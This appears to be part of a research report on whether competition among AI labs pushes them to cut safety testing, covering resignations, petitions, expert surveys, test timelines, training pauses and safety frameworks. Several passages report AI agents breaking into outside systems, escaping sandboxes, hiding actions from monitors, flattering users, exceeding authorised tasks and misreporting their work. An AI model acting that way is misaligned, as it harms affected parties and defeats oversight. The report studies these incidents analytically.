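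Kokotajlo said that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI). This was a prediction, but he also described a particular event, Microsoft's unapproved test in India. In August 2024 he told Fortune that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the long-term safety of AGI remained at OpenAI. The company's staff had many other job offers, so it is unclear how unusual these departures were without turnover figures for other teams.

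Several people left AI labs in 2026 with public warnings. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote in February that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he cited no specific decision as an example. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week because it had begun testing ads in ChatGPT. She feared ad revenue would tempt the company to break its own rules later. OpenAI said ads would not influence the model's answers.

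Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, left in March over the company's agreement with the Department of War. OpenAI had announced the agreement within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. Kalinowski said the company had rushed the announcement before defining the safeguards against autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already conceded that it should not have hurried and that the deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy". A competitor's dispute with the government had created the opening for the deal, but Altman said he had been trying to calm the conflict. OpenAI also later strengthened the wording on surveillance, so the haste may have done no lasting harm.

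Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew much more attention. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He said their safety research was inadequate under so much pressure, though he did not claim it was fake.

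In a post that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* quotes at length, Coxon said that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the dangers, whereas people at Anthropic understood them but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. This is testimony about his colleagues' beliefs, and it fits an explanation in which belief and competition together cause haste. He hoped that the labs would agree to slow down and thought that even a temporary ban on improving models' abilities might be necessary.

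In an interview with Mills, Coxon said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His testimony supports the claim that the incentive exists, but it is some evidence against the claim that the incentive had already changed a safety decision at Anthropic. However, he had been there for only four months and, as a pretraining researcher, might not have known about a decision to shorten a test.

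Coxon left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Mills that he therefore no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. He didn't say how much he gave up. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which might benefit if Anthropic's reputation suffered, but he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly and said that he was leaving the industry.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. These remarks could only embarrass his employer, so they are more credible as a statement of his beliefs. Anthropic's recent position was that it was taking steps to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict, according to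 Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

OpenAI also lost several safety leaders in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* lists Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, Joshua Achiam, a former head of mission alignment, Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who stayed less than a year. Axios does not report why they left, and people in such posts can get good offers elsewhere. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, thought more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused some of its work in August. If he is right, competition for staff can slow a lab down, because researchers who think it is moving too fast can leave for a competitor.

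Resignations are a biased sample of employees' views because people who are satisfied with their lab's decisions rarely say so when they leave. Those who leave quietly may have been unhappy too. Some leavers may exaggerate to justify what they gave up. But a vague account can still be honest, since a confidentiality agreement may let a former employee say that the culture is bad while forbidding her to describe the test that persuaded her. Current employees know more about recent decisions, but they risk their jobs and unvested shares by criticising them.

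### Safety teams, promotions and disputed dismissals

OpenAI created the Superalignment team and dissolved it less than a year later, after its two leaders left. In October 2024 it closed a group that advised on how ready the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence. Miles Brundage, who had led the group, said neither OpenAI nor any other lab was ready, but he left mainly because he wanted more freedom to publish. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded the small Mission Alignment team and made Achiam its chief futurist. Meta split up its Responsible AI team in 2023 and moved most of its members to work on generative AI.

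Each time, OpenAI said that the work would continue elsewhere, and it described the 2026 change as part of a routine reorganisation. This could be true. A safety researcher who sits with the people building a model may influence it more than a separate team that nobody consults. But a separate team can have its own budget and a manager whose career doesn't depend on the launch. Holmström and Milgrom's theory implies that separation is better when an employer can measure launches better than prevented accidents. To judge a reorganisation, outsiders would need to know how many people did the work before and after it, how much computing power they had and whether they could still delay a release.

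OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 led to a public dispute about whether the company punishes criticism. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, for allegedly leaking information. He said that he had only shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers for comments, and that managers were actually angry about a memo he had sent the board on weak security. OpenAI denied dismissing him for raising security concerns.

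In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president for product policy, after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination. She called the accusation false. The Wall Street Journal reported that she had earlier opposed the company's plan to allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. The company controls most of the records and Beiermeister has an obvious interest in being believed, so outsiders can't tell why she was dismissed.

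Even less is known about promotion, because no lab publishes figures showing whether it promotes staff more for launches than for caution. Public criticism did not stop two researchers from holding senior jobs. Hubinger kept his while saying that Anthropic had no plan for its hardest problem, and Leike found a new one within two weeks of criticising OpenAI. But both were already well known, and a junior tester might have much more reason to keep quiet.

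### What the signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" show

Unlike resignations, the petition "Pacing the Frontier" records the views of employees who stayed. Employees of competing labs published it on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the more than 1,200 signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

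The signatories are most worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control. They want the US government to help develop ways to slow progress, but they do not ask any lab to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted only the option to pause later, with a third party to support it, and not a pause now.

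At first sight, the signatories were acting against their own financial interests. Most of them probably hold shares whose value depends on rapid progress, and a government that gained the power to slow the labs might use it. Some worked at Anthropic, which was preparing to go public within months. Staff who cared only about their shares would have had no obvious reason to draw attention to the danger.

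But signing involved little risk or sacrifice. Few people could have feared for their jobs when a chief executive and two chief scientists had also signed, and no signatory had to give up shares or change anything at work. A slowdown that bound every lab might not even make the signatories poorer. Each lab could spend less on computing power without losing customers to a faster rival, and in Gan's model, labs are better off under a common rule. Tighter control could also protect the leading labs from new competitors.

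Anthropic fits this reading. In his commentary on the prospectus, Mowshowitz concludes that the company will let outside evaluators in regardless of what other companies do, but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. One would expect the same position from a company that sincerely fears the race and from one that wants to look responsible without giving anything up.

The signatories were a minority of the staff. According to Free Press Journal, Anthropic alone had more than 2,500 employees by November, more than twice the number who had signed across all the labs. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, distrusted the wording or never seen it. Even so, the signatures are good evidence that fear of competitors is common among the people who build the models, including those in charge. They don't show which tests or launches that fear has affected.

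### What 272 experts believe about competition

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from many countries to assess 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which people give ratings anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. This reduces the influence of famous or forceful panelists. The study had three rounds in late 2025, and experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about.

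One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. The experts rated its likely severity at 3.49 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), level with the highest scores in the study. They also estimated the chance of a catastrophe by late 2030. Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as an outcome such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or equally serious damage to society. The table gives the average estimates for four of the five most severe risks, first if organisations add no new safeguards and then if they add practical, cost-effective ones.

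| Risk | Severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | Chance of catastrophe, practical safeguards | Experts naming it as one of their three main concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | Not among the five most common |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |

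The experts' estimate for competitive dynamics fell by more than half when they assumed practical safeguards, a larger proportional fall than for the other three. The experts may think that governments and companies could control a race fairly easily, but Saeri and colleagues warn that they can't distinguish this from other explanations, such as safeguards that were already on the way. The experts had only a one-sentence description of the safeguards, so they may have imagined quite different policies.

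The experts also judged that the general public and AI users were the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and that developers of general-purpose models and governments had the most responsibility for reducing them. They considered these developers only moderately to highly vulnerable. This matches the critics' idea of an external cost.

The study can't confirm that idea, however, because the definition the researchers gave the experts already included the claim that competition increases the risk of unsafe releases. The experts estimated how bad the results would be, but they did not assess whether a particular lab had cut a test because of a rival. The definition also covers races between countries.

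The probabilities are averages of personal beliefs, and they look high. Even with practical safeguards, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. People who study AI risks for a living may be more worried than other experts, just as people who work at labs may be less worried. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates below 1% by 2030, but for far larger disasters, such as 800 million deaths.

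No comparable study covers the staff of frontier labs. One of the closest is a 2023 survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI, with 51 respondents from labs, universities and civil society. Nearly all agreed that labs should test models for dangerous capabilities before release and let outsiders audit them. The researchers did not ask whether commercial pressure stopped labs from following such practices.

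Labs can survey their employees, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it asked 132 of its engineers and researchers how AI had changed their work. An independent body could ask staff at several labs whether they had seen a manager shorten a safety test in the past year, what reason the manager gave and whether they had felt able to object. The survey would have to guarantee anonymity and include both current and former employees.

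## How testing, release and pause decisions have been made

Nobody has yet surveyed staff across the labs about shortened tests, so the evidence comes from individual decisions described by employees, journalists or the labs. Much of it concerns OpenAI, whose current and former employees have talked to reporters more than those at most other labs. OpenAI is therefore the best-documented lab, which doesn't necessarily mean it acts more hastily than the others.

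### GPT-4o's week of testing

OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference opened. The launch was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new safety framework. Three people familiar with the testing told the Washington Post, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, that some of the safety team felt pressure to hurry to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began, and testers squeezed the evaluations for catastrophic dangers into one week despite complaints from employees.

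A representative of the team that ran the tests agreed that the timing had been "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them. He had anticipated the problem and raised it in April with company leaders, including Mira Murati. They agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for weeks and arranged for human testers in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. A company spokesperson denied cutting corners, pointed out that OpenAI had held back some multimedia features for more safety work, and promised more time in future.

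Both sides therefore agree that the launch date limited the time for testing. The evidence that Google determined the launch date is circumstantial. A one-day gap is unlikely to be an accident, but OpenAI could have wanted to spoil Google's publicity without moving its launch forward by much. Companies without rivals also set launch dates that can leave testers short of time.

The fallback plan reduced the danger, because a bad result would have changed which version customers received. It did less to protect the quality of the review, since the team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that examines the results and advises the leaders, that it would have little time to analyse them. The case is good evidence that a deadline changed a safety process. The evidence that this change put the public at risk is weak, because employees expected the model to pass and nobody has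 identified a catastrophic danger that a longer test would have caught.

### From months to days

In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing time from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers of GPT-4, released in March 2023, had up to six months, but by April 2025 some testers had less than a week. Windows Central reports that, according to one person familiar with the GPT-4 testing, testers found dangerous capabilities two months in. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* links the change to competition with Google, Meta and xAI, and quotes a current tester: "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

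The contrast with GPT-4 fits the critics' account. OpenAI did most of GPT-4's testing before ChatGPT set off a contest among the big technology companies, when it was under less pressure to release quickly. But much else changed between 2022 and 2025, and there are three legitimate reasons a lab might need less time for testing.

OpenAI's main reply was that it had automated many of its tests. A program can put thousands of questions to a model and mark the answers overnight, whereas GPT-4's testers did much of their work by hand and invented some of the tests as they went. Automation explains why testing takes less time, but not why some tests are missing. Some of the slowest tests involve fine-tuning, in which the lab gives a copy of the model extra training to find out what a determined criminal could get from it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, a reasoning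 model from early 2025, mentioned such a result only for the older GPT-4o. The company replied that no standard requires fine-tuning tests, and that it follows best practice and documents what it does.

A lab also needs less time for testing when the new model is only slightly better than the last. When GPT-5 Pro scored half a point higher than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, there was little reason to repeat every test for dangerous abilities. Important changes don't always show up in benchmark scores, though. GPT-4o was only modestly better than its predecessor at written tasks, but its live speech brought new risks, such as imitating a real person's voice.

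The remaining explanation is that testers start before training ends, on intermediate versions called checkpoints. A former technical employee told the Financial Times that this was bad practice. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Whether testing a checkpoint is a problem depends on how far its score falls below the lab's limit. For example, a lab might decide to add safeguards once a model can complete half of a set of hacking tasks. If a checkpoint completes 15%, the last few weeks of training are unlikely to take the finished model past the limit, but if it completes 45%, the lab needs to test again.

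That reasoning works for abilities, which usually grow gradually, but a model's manner and willingness to please can change much faster, as OpenAI discovered two weeks after the Financial Times report.

### Pleasing users and answering Google

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and ChatGPT began to flatter its users and agree with almost anything they said. The company started to withdraw the update three days later. In its account of the mistake, OpenAI said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that had been keeping flattery in check.

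OpenAI's usual automated tests had looked fine, and a trial group of users liked the new version of the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to launch. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release.

OpenAI's account does not mention a rival's launch. Evidence that customers were pleased outweighed the testers' doubts, and a company with no competitors would also want to please its customers. OpenAI's admission is still better evidence of how a commercial measure affected a release than any anonymous complaint, since the company had nothing to gain by inventing it. Most users noticed the problem within days, and the quick reversal supports the view that markets correct faults that users can see. But the people at greatest risk from a flattering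 chatbot may have been the least likely to complain.

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, to very good reviews. On 1 December Sam Altman responded by declaring a "code red" at OpenAI, telling staff in a memo that improving ChatGPT was now the priority and that work on advertising, shopping and health agents would have to wait. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later. The Wall Street Journal reported that some employees had wanted to delay the release to improve the model, but executives had overruled them. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, said the company had been working on the model for many months and that the code red was not the reason for the release date.

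The memo shows that a competitor's launch can change what hundreds of people at a lab work on within two weeks, but not that anyone skipped a safety test. The employees in the Journal's account wanted a better model, though it is unclear whether that meant a safer one. OpenAI published a system card on the day of the launch. The competitive pressure behind the code red hurried that release but delayed some other products, including the advertising that later led Zoë Hitzig to resign.

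### System cards that came late

Outsiders learn about a lab's tests mainly from its system cards, and several cards have come out well after the models they describe. OpenAI published GPT-4o's card 87 days after launch. Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and opened it to free users within days, but did not publish a card until about three weeks later. The first version of the card was short and contained little about dangerous capabilities. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published its card on 20 August, six weeks later.

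Google said that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a model card when the model was no longer experimental and became generally available. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, likewise said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities before anything was public. Some of the sharpest criticism of xAI came from researchers at its competitors OpenAI and Anthropic, though they may have been right. OpenAI itself had released GPT-4.1 without a system card that April, saying that it was not a frontier model.

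Competition is a plausible cause of these delays. Google was trying to overtake OpenAI, and xAI launched Grok 4 about a month before GPT-5. A careful report takes time to write, and waiting for it delays sales. A late report isn't evidence that testing was late, because a lab could finish every test before launch and take six weeks to write up the results. But the public can't use a late report to find gaps in the tests before millions of people use the model. A lab also has less reason to test thoroughly before launch if it knows nobody will read its report until weeks later.

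### Dangerous abilities that customers want

According to Gizmodo, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of the model's cybersecurity abilities. It instead gave access to selected companies and organisations that maintain widely used software, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

Anthropic's decision to limit a model that excels at finding security flaws to selected organisations is among the best evidence that a lab will give up revenue to protect strangers. Such a model is valuable to paying customers, who were not demanding that Anthropic withhold it, and most of the harm from its misuse would fall on others. However, the sacrifice was only partial, because Anthropic could still charge the selected organisations, use the model in its own work and benefit from the publicity. A lab with a clear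 lead also loses less by waiting than one whose rivals are about to offer the same thing.

At about the same time, Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The company said this work took priority over everything else, including research, where necessary. At $600,000 each, near the middle of Anthropic's pay range for senior engineers, they would cost $90 million a year. That is trivial next to Anthropic's revenue, which was more than $5 billion a month by the third quarter. Anthropic may have lost much more revenue from products the engineers would otherwise have built. The reassignment began three months before any of the break-ins that the labs disclosed in July, so it can't have been a response to them.

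OpenAI chose a similar limited release for GPT-6 Cyber in November. The company rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its framework, and offered it first to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI said the model had helped produce working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, and that 588 of the flaws were previously unknown. It had reported 304 critical flaws to Linux's maintainers and proposed repairs. It planned to extend access within weeks to all approved customers in its programme for advanced security work.

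Selling in stages reduces the revenue a lab gives up by being cautious, since the customers who will pay most for such a model are often the ones it can most easily check. It also gives the lab a new temptation to loosen its checks, because each time it does so it gains more customers. The number of organisations given access and the number turned away would measure a lab's caution better than the date of the first release.

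### Pauses in training

Withholding a finished model protects people from misuse by its users, but it doesn't address trouble the model causes while the lab is still training or testing it. Such trouble occurred in the summer of 2026, and the labs responded with a series of pauses.

| Decision | What prompted it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses part of its training on models meant for release | The Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold until 28 August |
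| Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments | Unauthorised actions by Claude models in security tests | "Several weeks", and longer for some environments |
| Anthropic pauses outside security tests of unreleased models | The same incidents | "Several weeks" |
| OpenAI pauses training and internal use of its frontier models | A research model reaching the internet in September | 11 days |

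All four pauses followed an incident. They covered reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error to get high scores, which can teach it to cheat if cheating scores higher. In its August announcement, OpenAI said it had used the two weeks to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs continued. In a later post on the preparation of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it restarted the largest run only after setting stricter safety and security requirements.

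On 7 August, between the break-in and that announcement, OpenAI had also said it was slowing the release of Astra because of the model's cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing progress on one of its own models for that reason. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos from general release for the same reason four months earlier. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the slowdown. It had never given a launch date, so the length of the delay is unknown.

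Anthropic's public position was different. On 14 August it said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios described the two companies as diverging, with Anthropic, traditionally the more cautious, carrying on. But on 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described pauses of several weeks after the July incidents. Some of these were therefore probably under way at the time of the 14 August statement. The two statements are compatible, because Anthropic had stopped only certain kinds of training. According to OODA Loop, most of the paused training had resumed by the end of August, while some high-risk environments still awaited a manual review or better monitoring tools.

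Anthropic said nothing about its pause for a month, which is why Nolan (2026) called it the second leading lab to reveal one. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI announced its own pause without knowing that its closest rival had also slowed down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms need to see each other's progress to keep to a slower pace, but these labs both slowed down even though at least one could not see that the other had. That counts in the labs' favour, because neither was simply matching the other. However, a lab could just as easily have sped up without its rival noticing.

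Anthropic halted outside security tests after the models got onto the live internet during them. The halt prevented more break-ins, but outside tests are also part of safety work, so a lab that suspended them and kept to its release schedule would be taking more risk. Reuters reported that the tests had resumed by 31 August with new safeguards. Whether the gap delayed any release is not public.

The September pause was the broadest because it stopped OpenAI's staff from using its frontier models as well as training them. The company had teams of AI agents try to escape its restricted environments. The agents found software flaws and configuration mistakes that let them move between systems and reach the internet, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October.

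Eleven days is very little time for an overhaul of this kind. Three weeks later two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, published a pilot review from earlier in the year that had found further weaknesses. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the evaluators it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not checked the repairs. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether it restarted because the work was done or because waiting had become too expensive.

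OpenAI hasn't published the cost of either pause. It trained Astra on more than 100,000 specialised chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). As a rough estimate, if 100,000 chips worth $3 an hour each stood idle for two weeks, OpenAI would lose about $100 million. The true figure is probably lower, because OpenAI could use many of the chips for smaller runs or to serve customers. A company trying to raise $20 billion can afford such a loss. Losing customers to a rival during a long delay would cost far more, but both pauses were much shorter than the seven weeks that the median leading model stays ahead. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI will accept a modest loss after a serious incident, but how it would behave if a pause threatened its position is still unknown.

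### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 and build it into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests it gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks that users had authorised, without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

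Jain said the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which customers want, but also more willing to exceed its instructions to finish them. OpenAI announced the decision on 28 September, the day before its annual conference for software developers, which would have been a natural occasion to promote a new model. The decision suggests that OpenAI does not always put its launch schedule first.

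OpenAI had other reasons for caution that week. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, notes that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, while the industry faced pressure over misuse of its models. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had got into government websites without permission. Releasing a model known to exceed its authority would have been embarrassing, so concern for its reputation alone would have given the company a reason to delay.

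GPT-6.1 would also have been a poor product, because a business that hands its accounts to an AI agent needs to know what the agent did with them. Paying customers would have noticed and resented the fault that stopped it, so the decision fits the argument that the market rewards safety. The withholding of Mythos is stronger evidence of how a lab treats dangers that fall only on outsiders.

OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Its customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for an upgrade, depending on when in October OpenAI had meant to launch GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) points out that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI advertised that the new model beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test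 of professional work, at a fraction of the cost.

The dates raise the same suspicion as GPT-4o's launch the day before Google's conference, but here no account from inside the company describes testers under pressure. Training had resumed on 1 October. If GPT-6.2 went through any of its reinforcement learning after that, OpenAI fitted the rest of its training and its final tests into less than seven weeks. That could be enough time for a revision of a model whose faults the testers already knew. The release would be a clear case of haste if OpenAI turned out to have moved the date forward because of the listing, or to have loosened the standard that GPT-6.1 failed.

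### Meta's delay and the argument against waiting for others

Mark Zuckerberg disclosed on 15 September that Meta had postponed its Muse model for "several months" to work on safety and security. Answering the other labs' calls for a coordinated slowdown, he wrote, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would." The full post appears in ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026).

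Zuckerberg argued that a lab does not need an agreement with its rivals to be careful. He reasoned that people will not use agents that disobey them, so labs that neglect alignment will fall behind, and that labs also face heavy liability if their models do harm. He added that Meta had committed most of its computing power to serving users instead of racing towards AI that improves itself, and that other labs could do the same.

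If Zuckerberg's account is accurate, Meta's delay was by far the longest of 2026, and it contradicts the claim that no lab can wait. But Meta's advertising revenue made the delay easier to afford. Zuckerberg gave neither the original launch date nor the problems that the extra months solved, and he revealed the delay when it helped his argument against a slowdown. Companies postpone software for many reasons, and a model that is behind its rivals has to improve before anyone will buy it. Meta could support his account by publishing the test results that led it to wait.

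Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, argues that Meta's progress has ended any hope of pacing the industry, because coordination fails if one party refuses to take part. The race models support a weaker conclusion, since a lab that thinks the danger is great enough may wait whatever its rivals do. The short pauses of August and September went ahead without any commitment from Meta, but a year-long slowdown would be much harder to sustain without one.

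### Models that never reach the public

By late 2026, some of the most important decisions at Anthropic and OpenAI were about whether to release or train new models at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Both had unreleased models far more powerful than those on sale and had struggled to make them safe enough for the public. Some employees wanted to keep future models inside the labs, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

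Employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profit over safety. These fears are predictions, and although the employees know the models well, they may not know what the executives intend. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to improve security. If that delay did not follow an incident, it would be the only training pause known to have been made as a precaution.

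Neither company has announced a general halt. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) points out that OpenAI released two versions of GPT-6.2 on 17 November and another for everyday conversation on 23 November, all separate from the models under debate.

Keeping a model inside the lab protects the public from criminals who might buy access to it, but not from the model itself. Unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A lab can also use a withheld model to build the next one, so withholding its best model may not set it back much in a race towards self-improving AI. If the labs are competing in that race, a long gap between releases could mean either that they have become more careful or that they have found a more valuable use for their models than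 selling them.

### How to find out whether rivals shorten tests

The cases of haste and restraint come from what employees chose to leak and companies chose to announce, so a count of them is a poor guide to how often a rival's launch shortens a test. Measuring that would require a record of every significant release, including the many that nobody complained about.

For each release, researchers would need the dates on which testing began and ended, the hours that testers worked, and whether a rival's launch was close. Release dates are public, but labs do not usually publish a full record of when their tests ran. The researchers would also have to allow for the size of the change from the previous model. Suppose that a lab always tests a major model for 30 days and a minor update for 10, whatever its rivals do. It releases ten models close to a rival's launch, eight of them minor, and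 ten at other times, eight of them major:

| | Minor updates | Major models | Average testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to a rival's launch | 8 | 2 | 14 days |
| At other times | 2 | 8 | 26 days |

Competition has had no effect on how long the lab tests its models. Testing seems to shrink by 12 days when a rival is near because the lab keeps minor updates, which get less testing, ready for moments when it wants attention. Comparing major models only with major models, and minor with minor, would show this.

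Causation could also run the other way, because a lab that finishes testing early may launch sooner and provoke a rival into responding. Google's developer conference can help separate these explanations, since Google announces the date months ahead and doesn't base it on OpenAI's testing. If OpenAI tests comparable models for less time in the weeks before Google's conference than in the rest of the year, competition from Google is a likely cause. If testing is also shorter before OpenAI's own conference, deadlines in general are a more likely cause.

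Testing time could fall for reasons other than competition, but the pattern should be different. If labs automate their tests, testing should be shorter all year round, with the same list of tests. If they begin testing during training, it should start earlier but take as many hours in total. Only pressure from a rival should shorten testing when the rival's launch is close and let it lengthen again afterwards. A few years of data on releases from five labs might be enough to detect a drop by half, but not a drop of two days.

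Researchers should also record what a lab believed at the time because, like Hill and Stein's biologists, it may rush to beat a rival that doesn't exist. A dated message in which a manager moves a launch to an earlier date and cites a competitor as the reason would be stronger evidence than many suggestive coincidences.

The number of days spent testing is only a rough measure of safety. After its models broke into real systems, Anthropic said that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added tests for that behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, to see whether the model will stop or break the rules. Another month of the old tests might have found nothing. The most useful record would therefore list the tests a lab had planned for each model and any it dropped, with the date and reason.

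## How labs have changed and kept their written safety commitments

Outsiders can study labs' safety frameworks more easily than their test schedules, because labs publish the frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Outsiders can compare later versions with earlier ones to see where labs copied good practice from a rival and where they cited rivals as a reason to promise less.

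### How safety frameworks spread

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to bring in stricter safeguards if a model reached a stated level of danger, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time and ASL-3 covered more dangerous ones, while ASL-4 and above remained largely undefined. Anthropic says in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that it had hoped to start a "race to the top", in which labs would compete to strengthen their safeguards.

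Other labs did publish similar frameworks, but governments were pressing for them at the same time:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, make voluntary safety commitments to the White House |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its policy |
| October 2023 | Leading labs publish their safety practices at the British government's request, before a summit at Bletchley Park |
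| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise, at a summit in Seoul, to publish frameworks by February 2025 |
| February 2025 | Meta publishes a framework and xAI publishes a draft |

OpenAI is the best example of a lab copying Anthropic. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) came out three months after Anthropic's policy, with no legal deadline. But OpenAI had announced in October, in time for the British summit, that it was writing such a policy, so Anthropic's example was not the only influence. Anthropic says Google DeepMind also followed "within a few months", but Google DeepMind took eight months and published its framework four days before the Seoul summit.

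In Seoul, the companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. Meta published its framework a week before the February deadline. xAI met the deadline only with a draft, which it finished six months later. This timing suggests that the two companies were responding to the deadline rather than simply following Anthropic's example.

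Copying is easier to see in the safeguards. To meet its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers for help with weapons. Anthropic says some other companies have since added similar classifiers, and cites OpenAI's GPT-5. These safeguards protect third parties, and no American law required them. But the labs might have developed them independently, since their models became capable of giving this kind of help at about the same time.

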